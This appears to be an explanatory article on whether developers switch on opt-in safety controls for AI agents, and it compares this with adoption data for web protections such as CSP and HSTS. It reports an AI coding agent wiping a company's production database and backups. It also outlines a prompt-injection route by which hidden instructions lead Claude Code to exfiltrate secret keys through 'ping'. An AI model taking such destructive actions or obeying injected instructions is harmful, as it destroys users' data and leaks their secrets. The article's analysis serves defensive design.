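# Opt-in safety controls for AI agents: will developers use them?

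## What an opt-in safety control is and how to measure its protection

An AI agent is an AI model that calls tools in a loop. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command until it finishes the task or somebody stops it. Developers have built many protections to limit the damage when an agent chooses a harmful action or an attacker steers it. For example, sandboxes restrict which files, programs and networks an agent can reach, and approval gates hold an action until a person allows or refuses it. Many of these protections do nothing until somebody switches them on, so their effect depends partly on whether developers, companies and users do so. Browsers have supported optional protections for websites in the same way for over a decade. One is Content Security Policy (CSP), a header in which a site lists the scripts and other content that browsers should allow. Researchers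 have counted how many sites use these protections.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to clean up a company database. The assistant is the host, the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls. It connects to the database through a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for such connections. The model finds a table called "orders_old" that no recent code seems to mention and proposes to delete it, but the finance team's monthly report still uses that table.

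The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification dated 28 July, describes the order of events. The host fetches a list of the server's tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. The model picks a tool and writes a request to use it, here a delete tool with "orders_old" as its argument. The request is only text, so nothing has happened to the database yet. The host then sends the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns a result. The model reads the result and decides what to do next.

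The earliest protection on this path is the annotation, an optional label that a tool server's author uses to mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. An annotation can't block an action itself, but it gives the host a reason to do so. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) described the usual case, in which a user asks to delete old files, the model selects a delete tool, and the host lists the files before the tool runs. They also warned that a server's author can label a tool read-only even though it deletes files.

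An approval gate usually sits in the host, between the model's request and the message to the tool server. The server can also request input from the user, through what MCP calls elicitation. For example, a server that receives a call to delete a table can return a result marked "input_required" instead of deleting it. The host then shows the user the question and sends the call again with the answer attached.

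On the server, authentication establishes who is calling, and permissions determine what that caller may do. If the developer's login is read-only, the deletion fails regardless of what the model requested or the developer clicked. A sandbox is harder to classify because its effect depends on where the risky code runs. If the assistant can reach only a test copy of the database, the deletion doesn't affect the real data. But a sandbox around programs on the developer's laptop doesn't restrict a tool server in a data centre unless it also blocks the connection to that server.

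The log comes last. It prevents nothing, but if the record survives, it may let someone work out what happened and restore the table before the finance team needs it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national cyber agencies, advises running agents where they cannot write to the logs.

All of these sit outside the model. A model company can also train a model to ask before deleting things. That helps, but Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that such a guarantee holds only with some probability, which depends on the input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing every limit at the boundary where its actions take effect.

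Something close to the database example happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a rental management platform. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The company's founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. By that account, the infrastructure provider's interface let one call wipe a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume, and the access tokens' permissions extended across environments. If the account is right, a narrower token would have stopped the call, as would a confirmation step that the agent could not answer on its own.

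### Opt-in, default-on and compulsory controls

An opt-in control does nothing until a developer, operator or user switches it on, like a burglar alarm that someone has to set. A default-on control works from installation, but someone can switch it off. For example, many cars have a key switch that turns off the front passenger airbag when a child seat is there. The people bound by a compulsory control either cannot switch it off or are forbidden to by a rule or law. A microwave oven, for instance, has no setting that lets its owner run it with the door open.

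These labels mean little until one says for whom. At least six parties make choices that bear on the deletion of "orders_old".

| Party | What it chooses | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | How to train the model | How readily the model proposes deleting a table |
| Host maker | Which gates and sandboxes the host has, and their settings at installation | Whether a prompt appears before a deletion |
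| SDK maker (an SDK is a software kit from which developers build their own agent applications) | The starting settings of every application built on the kit | Whether a home-made assistant has an approval gate at all |
| Tool-server author | Tools, annotations, authentication | Whether a delete tool exists and carries a warning label |
| Deploying organisation | Credentials, permissions, company-wide settings | Whether the assistant gets the live database or a copy |
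| User | Answers to prompts, settings for the session | Whether to click "allow", or to turn the prompts off |

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the roles similarly and adds the outside parties that agents deal with, such as merchants and websites. One firm often fills several of these roles. For example, a company that trains a model and sells a coding assistant built on it is both model company and host maker.

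The same control can be opt-in for one party, on by default for another and compulsory for a third. Suppose the SDK maker includes an approval gate but leaves it off. The gate is then opt-in for the host maker who builds on that SDK. If the host maker switches it on before shipping, the deploying organisation receives a control that is on by default. If the organisation then locks the setting, the gate is compulsory for the developer who uses the host. But if the host maker had left the gate off and offered no setting for it, neither the organisation nor the developer could have switched it on.

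MCP's annotations work this way in practice. Under the specification, a tool with no annotations counts as possibly destructive by default. But MCP maintainers report that many servers ship without annotations and that hosts vary in how strictly they apply this cautious default. It therefore protects users only in hosts whose makers have chosen to implement it.

The wording of the standard leaves many of these choices open. MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD a recommendation. A person SHOULD always be able to deny a tool call, and hosts SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and log tool use. Tool servers MUST have proper access controls, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) found in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that many implementations leave out authentication entirely. The NSA published its review in May, before the current version of the specification, but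 new wording alone would not change much. MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", according to the protocol's own documentation, which the NSA quotes. A requirement is therefore enforced only if somebody checks for it and rejects software that doesn't meet it.

### Effective coverage

Asking whether a control exists, or even whether it is on, leaves out most of what can go wrong. A fuller measure is effective coverage, the share of cases in which a control is supported, switched on, correctly configured and in force when the risky action comes:

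**effective coverage = supported × switched on × correctly configured × in force at the moment of risk**

A case is one risky action, such as a proposed deletion. Each factor is a share of the cases that passed the previous step.

*Supported* means that the software can apply the control at all. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), hosts and servers declare which features they support, including elicitation. If a server relies on elicitation to ask users to confirm deletions, but the host cannot display the question, the case counts as unsupported, however careful everyone was. *Switched on* is the factor most people have in mind when they ask about uptake.

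Whether a control is *correctly configured* is harder to see. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it let the network command "ping" run without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could hide an instruction in a code file, have the agent read secret keys, and send them out in the address lookup that "ping" performs. The approval control was supported and turned on, but its list of exceptions wrongly included "ping".

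The phrase *in force at the moment of risk* excludes controls that have lapsed or that a past decision has already satisfied. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe systems that check permissions only at start-up and then reuse the stored answer, which lets an attacker exploit an outdated "allow". The NSA notes that a tool server a user has already approved can often gain new abilities without a new request for consent. A developer who clicked "always allow" when the server could only read tables effectively has no gate on the abilities it gains later.

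Some invented round numbers show how the losses add up. Out of 1,000 proposed deletions, let 90% happen in software that supports an approval gate, which leaves 900. Somebody has switched the gate on in 40% of those, leaving 360. Half of these gates have correct rules, leaving 180, and in 80% of those the gate is still in force when the deletion comes. That makes 144 cases:

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.144, or 14.4%

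No single figure in the chain looks alarming, and someone who read only that 90% of the software supports approval gates would greatly overestimate the protection they provide.

Each share is measured only among cases that passed the earlier steps, so multiplying the shares does not assume that the steps are independent. But each share must use the right denominator. If the gate is on in 40% of *all* cases in a survey, that figure already accounts for lack of support, and multiplying it by 0.9 would count the same loss twice.

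The formula also shows how changing the default could affect coverage. If the gate came switched on and everybody left it on, the second factor would rise to 1 and coverage to 36%, and faulty rules would become the largest loss. But the third factor, the share of correct configurations, would probably not stay at a half. People who choose to switch a control on may well take more care over its rules, in which case adding everybody else would lower that share. A maker who ships good rules with the default could raise it instead, so the direction of the change has to be measured.

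### Counting servers, users and harm

Any such share depends on what one counts. In another invented example, two of ten tool servers require authentication. Those two are large and well run, and they handle 900 of the 1,000 calls that agents make in a day. Twenty of the day's calls delete data, and 15 of those go to the eight small servers that don't require authentication. Authentication is therefore required by 20% of the servers, for 90% of all calls, and for 25% of the calls that delete data.

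| Unit counted | With authentication | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Calls | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Deletions | 5 | 20 | 25% |

All three shares are correct, but they measure different things. The share of servers, or of websites with a CSP header, shows how developers behave. The share of calls is closer to what an average user encounters. The share of deletions matters most for safety, and it is usually the hardest to measure because outsiders can scan public software but rarely see how people use it.

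GitHub's tool server has a read-only mode, which about 17% of users enable, according to Model Context Protocol maintainers. That share doesn't measure how much protection the mode provides. Some of those users may never have meant to change anything through an agent, in which case the mode blocks very little, or they may be the users with the most to lose.

Effective coverage counts the cases in which a control was in place to act, but it doesn't measure how much harm the control prevented. Even a gate that works perfectly depends on the person answering it, and the Frontier Model Forum raises the concern that prompts users click through create an illusion of oversight. The agent may also reach the same end with a different tool, or the table that the control protected may have been useless. The stakes vary too, since losing one live customer database can do more harm than losing a thousand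 scratch tables. An estimate of harm prevented would have to multiply coverage by how often the control works once in force, and weight each case by what was at stake.

### Fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for computer security. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access by default, and its rules list the conditions under which access is allowed. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who proposed it in 1965.

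They gave two reasons. First, nobody will think properly about every object in a large system, and an object that nobody thought about is safer closed than open. Second, errors are easier to notice in a list of permissions than in a list of prohibitions. An error in a list of permissions tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains, so it is found quickly. If a prohibition is wrong, it tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

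The principle concerns what a mechanism does when no rule applies, not whether the mechanism is on. A sandbox can be on by default and still allow every network address that isn't explicitly forbidden, while an opt-in approval gate, once on, can hold every call that isn't explicitly allowed. But both reasons for the principle also apply to whether a control is on by default. If nobody thinks to turn on an opt-in control, the deployment gets no protection from it. A missing approval gate also produces no error message, and the assistant works normally without it, so developers may not notice the gap until the assistant does damage, such as deleting a table that somebody needed.

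With agents, developers must also decide what happens when a check cannot run. If the assistant tidies the database overnight and nobody is there to answer the prompt, the gate can fail closed and refuse the deletion, or fail open and allow it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend failing closed, with agents stopping and passing uncertain cases to a human reviewer. That leaves the job unfinished in the morning, and people who run into this often enough have a reason to switch the gate off. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles addresses this difficulty by requiring protection to be easy enough for people to apply correctly as a matter of routine. They offered all eight as warnings rather than absolute rules.

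## How quickly websites switched on optional protections

Data from the web show how many people apply an optional protection, which is the "switched on" factor in effective coverage. Anyone can request a page and read the headers returned with it, and researchers have done this for over a decade, for up to a million sites at a time.

### How researchers count uptake

Researchers can measure how many websites use a protection with a crawler, a program that takes a ranked list of popular sites, requests each one, follows any redirects and records the headers in the response. The security researcher Scott Helme (2026) has such figures going back to August 2015. On 13 June 2026 his crawler requested the top million sites, and 819,002 responded. It also looked up each site's records in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names like example.com into network addresses.

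Helme's crawler loads only the home page, so it misses sites that protect only their more sensitive pages, such as those that handle payments or personal data. Helme runs Report URI, a service that collects CSP error reports, and he says that many of his customers use CSP only on account and payment pages. *On the Content Security Policy Violations due to the Same-Origin Policy* (Some, Bielova and Rezk, 2017) reports a crawl that followed links from the home pages of 9,885 popular sites and visited about 1.1 million pages. Only 228 of the sites (2.3%) had a CSP on the home page, but 523 (5.3%) had one somewhere, so a home-page crawl would have missed more than half of the sites that used it. A home-page crawl can also overstate protection, because a site that counts as an adopter may leave many of its pages without a policy. Only 2% of all the pages visited had one.

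*Security* (2025), a chapter of HTTP Archive's Web Almanac, a regular survey of the web, relies on a crawler that doesn't log in. The crawler gets only public pages, so it can't count the sites that clear a browser's stored data when a user logs out. Some rules also don't appear in the headers, because the server applies them to incoming requests.

Helme also found 163,114 sites sending X-XSS-Protection, nearly as many as send CSP and slightly more than in 2022, although browsers have removed the feature it controls. Presumably these headers come from old configuration files and copied templates, and some of the useful headers in the counts probably do too. The number of sites that send a header is therefore larger than the number of people who decided to send it.

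The choice of sites also changes the result. X-Frame-Options, a header that stops other sites from showing a page inside their own, appears on 67% of the thousand most popular sites in HTTP Archive's Web Almanac but on only 30% of all the sites it covers. Helme found it on 40% of the sites that responded. *Fetch Me If You Can* (Bernardo, Ploner and colleagues, 2026) found it on 51%, using the same ranking a year earlier. That study collected many addresses on each site, which may explain part of the gap. Because crawls differ this much on a simple header, a difference of a few points between two of them means little.

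### The counts from 2015 to 2026

Besides CSP, Helme's series covers HSTS, DNSSEC and security.txt. HSTS (HTTP Strict Transport Security) is a header that a site sends to make browsers use only encrypted connections to it for a set time. DNSSEC adds signatures to a site's DNS records so that software can detect forged ones. A security.txt file contains instructions for reporting security flaws in the site.

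| Protection | Aug 2015 | Mar 2020 | Jun 2022 | Jun 2026 | Share of responding sites, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 1,365 | 51,986 | 79,549 | 170,057 | 20.8% |
| HSTS | 11,308 | 132,466 | 188,492 | 252,846 | 30.9% |
| DNSSEC | – | – | – | 73,405 | 9.0% |
| security.txt | – | – | about 9,000 | 9,927 | 1.2% |

The number of sites sending a CSP rose 125-fold, but it grew fastest early on, from a tiny base. It more than doubled each year on average between August 2015 and March 2020, and has grown by about 21% a year since. Nearly eleven years after the first count, about four in five sites still send no CSP, and many of the sites that send one use weak settings.

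HSTS has led from the start, though its growth has slowed from about 17% a year between 2020 and 2022 to under 8% since. This may be partly because HSTS makes sense only for sites that already use encrypted connections throughout. But 658,038 sites now redirect visitors to encrypted connections, and the number that send HSTS is only 38% of that.

HTTP Archive's Web Almanac reports similar results for a much larger sample of tens of millions of pages. CSP use rose from 18.5% in 2024 to 21.9% in 2025, and HSTS reached 36% of mobile pages. The two sources differ more on security.txt. Helme's count grew by only 10% in four years, while the Almanac's share rose from 1% to over 1.7% in one year. Helme counts only valid files, and at least a quarter of the Almanac's files break the standard, for example by leaving out the expiry date. Excluding those would lower the Almanac's share to about 1.3%,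 close to Helme's 1.2%, but wouldn't explain the difference in growth.

### Fetch Metadata, a protection that headers do not reveal

Fetch Metadata is a useful test of optional protection because browsers already send the information websites need to use it. Google proposed it in 2019, and all major browsers now add a few headers to the requests they send over encrypted connections. These headers indicate whether a request comes from the same site or another one, what kind of request it is, and how the browser will use the response, such as displaying it as an image.

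If someone who is logged in to a bank visits a malicious page, the page can make their browser submit the bank's transfer form. The request's headers show that it started on another site, so the bank's server can refuse it, but only if a developer has written a rule that checks the headers.

Since such a rule never appears in a response header, Bernardo and colleagues inferred it from how servers behaved. Between June and August 2025 their crawler visited the home pages of the top million sites and collected the addresses that each page linked to, loaded or used in forms. It picked up to 50 addresses per site and sent each of them 28 requests:

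1. Ten ordinary requests, with headers describing a visitor who moves around within the site. These showed how the address normally responds.
2. Eight requests with other headers, for example ones describing an image that another site is trying to load.
3. Ten more ordinary requests, to check that the address still responded as before.

The researchers inferred a rule if the server treated the ordinary requests alike but refused some of the others or answered them with a differently structured page. Because web pages change for many reasons, the researchers repeated the test ten times wherever they had found a rule, and kept only the addresses where it turned up at least nine times. They also ignored the refusals that servers send to visitors who make too many requests. On a test application with 12 protected addresses, the method found every rule and raised no false alarms. It detected rules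 equally well on a set of real sites, including some of Google's, that the researchers had checked by hand.

The researchers found rules on 2,295 of the top million sites, or 0.23%. In the top thousand, 28 sites (2.8%) had rules, and 26 of those belonged to Google or Meta. Across the whole million, the two companies owned 221 of the sites with rules, or 9.6%.

Much of the remainder came from groups of sites that shared the same rule. One unusual rule appeared on 244 sites that all seemed to run on the cloud platform Chatium, and another on 196 sites, most of them forums built with the vBulletin software. So the number of developers who chose Fetch Metadata themselves is probably well below 2,295. On the median protected site, the rules covered only 2.17% of the tested addresses.

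The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the method discards addresses that don't respond to both of its request types and works without logging in. To check the effect of logging in, the researchers registered on 61 sites and found no rules there either. Rules are therefore unlikely to be common behind logins, but a sample of 61 could easily miss a rate of 1%, four times the published rate.

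The low uptake is surprising, because a basic rule takes only a few lines of code and seems to break little. Bernardo and colleagues cite a rollout across more than 500 Google services in which only 3% of addresses needed an exemption. They suggest that uptake is low partly because older protections, which the browser enforces by itself once a site sends a header, already cover many of the same attacks. They also point out that the popular tools for building websites don't include the newer protection. They searched for ready-made support and found none for the frameworks Django, Flask, Laravel and Spring Boot, or for the web servers Apache and Nginx. Even ready-made support would leave some work. Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025) note in *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* that developers who take a security feature from a library must still write and maintain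 extra security-critical code to integrate it.

There is little direct evidence for either explanation. Bernardo and colleagues surveyed 100 developers to learn more, but set the results aside because most of the written answers were careless or looked like a language model had written them.

### Why some protections spread faster than others

After attackers broke into the certificate company DigiNotar in 2011, engineers added several protections to encrypted web connections. Amann, Gasser and colleagues (2017) graded ten of them by the effort required of a site's operator and the risk that a mistake would take the site offline. They compared these grades with the number of domains using each protection in spring 2017. Seven of the ten show the pattern and its exceptions.

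| Protection | What it does | Effort | Risk | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrade protection | Stops attackers from forcing a connection onto older, weaker encryption | None | Low | 49.2 million |
| Certificate Transparency, proof inside the certificate | Shows that the site's certificate is in a public log | None | None | 7.0 million |
| HSTS | Makes browsers use encrypted connections | Low | Low | 0.9 million |
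| Key pinning | Makes browsers accept only the keys the site lists | High | High | 6,616 |
| CAA | Lists the companies that may issue the site's certificates | Medium | Low | 3,057 |
| TLSA | Publishes certificate details in DNS | High | Medium | 973 |
| Certificate Transparency, proof in a separate message | Same as above, by another route | Low | None | 191 |

Amann and colleagues concluded that protections requiring little effort and carrying little risk spread furthest. The table supports this less firmly than it first appears to, because operators don't really opt in to the two most common protections. Downgrade protection comes with the encryption software, and certificate companies do the logging. Without those two, the main evidence left is HSTS, which an operator can copy from a tutorial. The last row contradicts the pattern. Sending the proof in a separate message took little effort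 and carried no risk, but only 191 domains did so, perhaps because others could get the same benefit from their certificates without doing anything.

Risk does seem to have held back key pinning. An operator who listed a wrong key could lock visitors out of the site, as the same researchers explained in APNIC's *Mission accomplished?* (2017), and Google announced that year that Chrome would drop the feature. The history of CAA suggests that adoption also depends on whether a protection has any effect. In April 2017 certificate companies did not yet have to check the CAA record, so writing one achieved little. A rule requiring them to check came into force in September. Although the record was no easier to write than before, by December the researchers counted about 113,000 domains with one, up from about 3,000.

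CSP takes more work than anything else in that table, except perhaps key pinning and TLSA. For *12 Angry Developers*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 developers with experience of CSP, then watched them write a policy for a small note-taking application. Much of the trouble came from inline scripts, which are pieces of code written directly into a page. A browser can't tell a developer's inline scripts from ones an attacker has inserted, so a CSP that restricts scripts blocks them all unless the developer makes exceptions. The developer has to move each script into a separate file or label it, for example with a random number that changes every time the page loads. Code attached to buttons and other page elements can't carry that number, so developers usually have to rewrite it.

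Eight of the 12 had problems with inline scripts, and eight with code attached to page elements. Six had trouble with their frameworks, five with old code, and four with outside libraries or services, such as advertising, that work only under a looser policy. Four found CSP hard to maintain because each new feature may need a new policy entry.

A mistake in the policy can stop the site from working. One participant said it is "very easy to break your site with CSP", giving the example of a developer who forgets to allow a payment method that loads on only one page. To catch such mistakes, developers can use CSP's trial mode, in which the browser reports what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. Five participants complained of false reports, which visitors' browser extensions can trigger, and four complained of the number of reports.

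The amount of work required may also have influenced which kind of CSP spread. The most common policy in HTTP Archive's Web Almanac, which makes up 23% of CSP headers on mobile pages, only instructs browsers to upgrade insecure requests to encrypted ones. It does nothing against injected scripts, but it requires none of the rewriting that Roth and colleagues observed.

All 12 participants had already worked with CSP, so their experiences can't explain why other developers never tried it. Amann and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their data, which can't show whether operators who went without a protection had weighed the effort and risk, didn't care, or had never heard of it.

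Much of the benefit is also hard to see. A missing CSP, like a missing approval gate, produces no error message. Even a good policy against script attacks helps only when another defence fails and an attacker gets a script into the page, whereas a broken payment page costs money the same day. Five participants in Roth and colleagues' study said they used CSP mainly to limit script attacks, and four named outside pressure from security testers or consultants.

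The site's owner also has to pay for the rewriting in advance, while the people who lose their money or control of their accounts in a successful attack are mostly visitors. Ten of the 12 participants gave lack of time or money as a reason for missing or weak policies, often alongside lack of knowledge, and half admitted that security often comes second during development.

DNSSEC fits this account, though Helme gives no reason for its persistently low count. The owner of a domain has to sign its records and keep the signatures valid, a mistake can make the whole domain unreachable for some visitors, and nobody notices when everything works. The low uptake of security.txt is harder to explain by effort or risk. The file is a few lines of text and can't break anything, but 99 in 100 sites don't have a valid one. Perhaps the benefit is too small for most of them. The file helps only owners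 who want strangers to report security flaws and can act on the reports, and many small sites probably have nobody who would read them.

Sites that adopt an obscure optional protection already tend to be better protected than most. Bernardo and colleagues found that 53% of sites with Fetch Metadata rules also used CSP to control which sites may embed their pages, compared with 15% of the top million sites. In 2017, 92% of domains with key pinning also had HSTS, compared with 3.4% of all responding domains.

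## Why many protections that are switched on do not work

When a crawler finds a CSP header, researchers learn only that the site has switched the protection on. The policy's contents determine whether it would stop an attack, and the "correctly configured" factor in effective coverage accounts for this. Researchers can measure that factor too, because a site has to send the whole policy to every visitor's browser.

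### How CSP stops an injected script

Suppose an online shop lets customers write reviews. If the shop's software copies a review into the page without checking it, an attacker can post a review that contains a script. The browser of anyone who opens the page then runs the script with the same powers as the shop's own code, so the script can, for example, read what the visitor types or place orders in the visitor's name. This attack is called cross-site scripting.

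CSP gives the browser grounds to refuse the script. The shop could send this policy with the page:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' maps.example
```

The "script-src" rule lists the places that scripts may come from, here the shop's own address ('self') and a map service. The browser runs script files from those two places and blocks files from anywhere else, such as the attacker's server. It also blocks every inline script, including the code in the review.

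But if the shop's basket also depends on inline scripts, it stops working. The quickest fix is to add the keyword 'unsafe-inline' to the rule, which permits all inline scripts. The basket then works again, but the script in the attacker's review can run too. The policy still blocks files from the attacker's server, but the attacker doesn't need them because the review contains the whole attack.

A nonce, or "number used once", solves this problem. The shop's server makes up a random value each time it sends the page, and puts it both in the policy and in the tag of each of its own scripts:

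```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-r4Xb81'

<script nonce="r4Xb81"> (the basket's code) </script>
```

The attacker wrote the review before this value existed and can't include it, so the browser runs the basket's code and blocks the review's. Real nonces should be much longer than this one, so nobody can guess them. If a policy contains both a nonce and unsafe-inline, current browsers ignore unsafe-inline, which developers often leave in for old browsers that don't support nonces.

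Allowing a domain can let an attacker run code on the page again. Suppose the shop adds maps.example back to its list. Like many services, the map service can deliver its data as a small script. The shop's page requests the data and names the function that should receive it, and the service returns a script that begins with that name. If the service copies whatever name it receives, the attacker can post a review containing a script tag that requests map data and gives malicious code as the function name. The browser runs the returned script because it comes from an allowed address.

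Nobody made an obvious mistake here. The map service's feature was harmless until the shop's policy approved everything on the service's domain. Claude Code's exception for the "ping" command had the same weakness, because it approved a tool by name without limiting what an attacker could do with it.

A policy also protects only the page it arrives with. When a page displays another page from the same address in a frame, browsers let scripts on each read the other's contents. An attacker who injects a script into a shop's unprotected help page can therefore read the protected checkout page that displays it. Somé and colleagues judged at least 31% of the pages with a policy to be potentially vulnerable to problems of this kind.

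### What real policies allow

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) examined how often such holes occur. The researchers worked at Google and used its search index, which held about 106 billion pages crawled within about 20 days. About 1.7 million hostnames sent a CSP, but a million of them ran on five e-commerce applications that used only a few different policies. The researchers therefore counted each distinct policy once, which left 26,011.

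They then looked for four faults that let an injected script run:

- unsafe-inline without a nonce
- no rule for plug-ins such as Flash, which could run scripts too
- a rule that allows scripts from any address
- an allowed domain that an attacker can use as in the map example

For the last check, they searched the index for domains that build scripts from the visitor's request, or that host AngularJS, a popular library that can run code hidden in a page's text.

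Of the 22,425 policies that were in force and tried to restrict scripts, 94.7% had at least one of these faults, and 87.6% had the first. Of the 2,437 policies that contained neither unsafe-inline nor a rule allowing any address, an attacker could still get past 51%, mostly through an allowed domain. An attacker could use 14 of the 15 most commonly allowed domains this way. Long lists of allowed domains were especially weak, and the median policy allowed 12.

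These figures show how many policies would fail if an attacker injected a script, not how many sites an attacker could break into. A site with a useless policy is still safe from this attack if its own code has no flaw. Flash is gone, so a repeat of the study today would drop the second check, but this would change little because only 14% of the stricter policies lacked the plug-in rule, while 42% allowed an unsafe domain.

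*Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) tracked 10,000 sites that had stayed popular from 2012 to 2018, using the headers that the Internet Archive had saved for each, up to one copy a day. By December 2018, 1,032 of the sites enforced a CSP, but only 421 of those tried to restrict scripts. About 90% of these 421 used unsafe-inline without a nonce.

The study also found that 50 of the 373 sites that allowed scripts from named domains had at some point listed a domain that had expired, contained a typing error or pointed to a private network address. Checking the policy alone would not reveal these faults. Anyone can register an expired domain and serve scripts from it. The credit agency Experian had a misspelt domain in its policy for seven months.

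Helme found unsafe-inline in 46.8% of 170,057 policies in June 2026, while HTTP Archive's Web Almanac found it in 92% of policies in 2025. The two sources differ mostly in which policies they count, so the lower figure may not mean that policies have improved. Helme also found that 24.7% of policies use a nonce and that only 318 sites require Trusted Types, a newer feature that makes the browser refuse plain text wherever a page's own scripts could turn it into code.

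| Source | Policies counted | With unsafe-inline | With a nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016 | Distinct policies that restrict scripts | 87.6%* | 0.9% |
| Roth and colleagues, 2018 | Popular sites that restrict scripts | about 90%* | 5% |
| HTTP Archive's Web Almanac, 2025 | Policies with a script-src rule | 92% | about 20% |
| Helme, 2026 | All policies on home pages | 46.8% | 24.7% |

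*Leaves out policies in which a nonce cancels unsafe-inline.

Helme's total includes policies that have no rule for scripts and so no reason to use unsafe-inline. Among policies that do restrict scripts, the share with unsafe-inline has barely changed in nine years. But nonces have become much more common, and browsers ignore unsafe-inline when a policy also has a nonce.

Any crawl may also miss policies that other visitors get. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (Chouaki, Agarwal and Siby, 2026) compared what the same 10,000 popular sites sent to machines in Algeria, Germany, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and found that 7.5% of the sites varied their CSP by location. Some of these differences may be harmless, such as a local server's name in the policy.

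### From 20.8% of sites to the share that CSP protects

Helme's figures allow a first estimate of how many sites a policy protects. Of the sites that responded, 20.8% send a policy. Excluding the 79,464 whose policies contain unsafe-inline leaves 90,593, or about 11% of the sites that responded.

As an estimate of the protected share, that 11% is inflated by many policies that never restrict scripts, such as those that only upgrade insecure requests. It also misses some protected sites because it leaves out those that use unsafe-inline together with a nonce, which overrides unsafe-inline.

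Of the sites that responded, 41,936 (5.1%) had a nonce. But a nonce works only if it changes with every response, and often it doesn't. Golinelli, Bonomi and Crispo (2023), in *The Nonce-nce of Web Security*, crawled up to 100 pages on each of the 50,000 most popular sites and found 2,271 sites with nonces. They requested each page twice, and on 598 of those sites (26%) at least one nonce stayed the same.

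They then made the request again without the cookies from the earlier visits, as a new visitor would. On 561 of the 598 sites the value was still the same. An attacker can visit such a site, copy the nonce from the page and put it in the injected script.

The researchers traced 342 of the cases to the site's own software, and 219 of those sites used the same nonce in every response. In the other 256 cases, the software produced fresh nonces, but a cache, which stores copies of pages to deliver them faster, kept serving an old copy. These cases are harder to exploit because the attacker can read the stored nonce but can't add a review to the stored copy. The attacker therefore needs a flaw in the scripts that run in the visitor's browser.

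If reuse is about as common across the top million sites today, about 4% of responding sites send a nonce they don't reuse. This estimate is rough because it leaves out sites that restrict scripts strictly without nonces, for example by keeping all their code in separate files, and includes sites where an allowed domain gives the attacker another way in. Even so, it suggests that only about one in five sites with a CSP gets real protection from it against injected scripts.

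Some of the other four in five sites send a CSP only to stop other sites from framing their pages, or to load everything over encrypted connections, and it does both well. Roth and colleagues found 251 sites that had adopted the upgrade rule while moving to encrypted connections. Within a month of the change, the start pages of 77 of them still contained old, unencrypted links, which the rule kept working. A count of CSP headers therefore combines several protections, and the one that CSP's designers had in mind is the rarest.

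### Half-finished settings and permanent trials

HSTS is far simpler than CSP, but most sites leave part of it out. A browser starts requiring encrypted connections to a site only after it receives the site's HSTS header, so an attacker on the same network can still intercept the first visit. Browsers therefore include a built-in list of sites that they always connect to over encryption. A site qualifies for the list if its header meets three conditions.

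| Condition | Sites | Share of HSTS sites |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts at least a year | 174,988 | 69.2% |
| Covers all subdomains, such as mail.example.com | 125,826 | 49.8% |
| Asks for a place on the list | 73,792 | 29.2% |
| All three | 53,019 | 21.0% |

An HSTS header that misses one of these conditions still gives some protection, unlike a CSP with unsafe-inline. For example, a header that lasts a year but covers only the main address protects people who return to that address within the year. So 21% is the share with the most complete protection, and the share with some protection is much higher. HTTP Archive's Web Almanac found that only about 4% of HSTS headers set the duration to zero, which switches the protection off.

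Site owners may have good reasons to be cautious about HSTS. Once a browser has received the HSTS header, it refuses unencrypted connections until the header's time limit expires, even if the owner discovers that an old subdomain still needs them. Roth and colleagues suspect that this loss of control explains why nearly half of the sites that used CSP to upgrade insecure requests did not send HSTS, although it is no harder to set up.

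Key pinning (HTTP Public Key Pinning, or HPKP) was an extreme case of this danger. A site sent browsers a list of its encryption keys and told them how long to remember it, say two months. During that time, the browser refused any connection to the site that didn't use one of those keys. This stopped attackers who had obtained a false certificate from a company like DigiNotar.

But suppose the site's server broke down and the owner had no usable copy of the keys. The owner could get a new certificate with a new key within the hour. Browsers that had never visited the site would accept it, but regular visitors' browsers would reject it for up to two months. The owner couldn't send them a corrected list, because the list travelled over the same connection that they were rejecting. An attacker who briefly took over a site could cause the same damage on purpose by pinning a key that the owner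 didn't have.

Google went ahead with its plan to drop key pinning from Chrome, and by 2020 Helme was writing about its removal. Key pinning was a strong protection when everything went right, but a mistake could do more damage to the site than the rare attack it guarded against. The site's owner couldn't undo such a mistake, so even trying out key pinning was dangerous.

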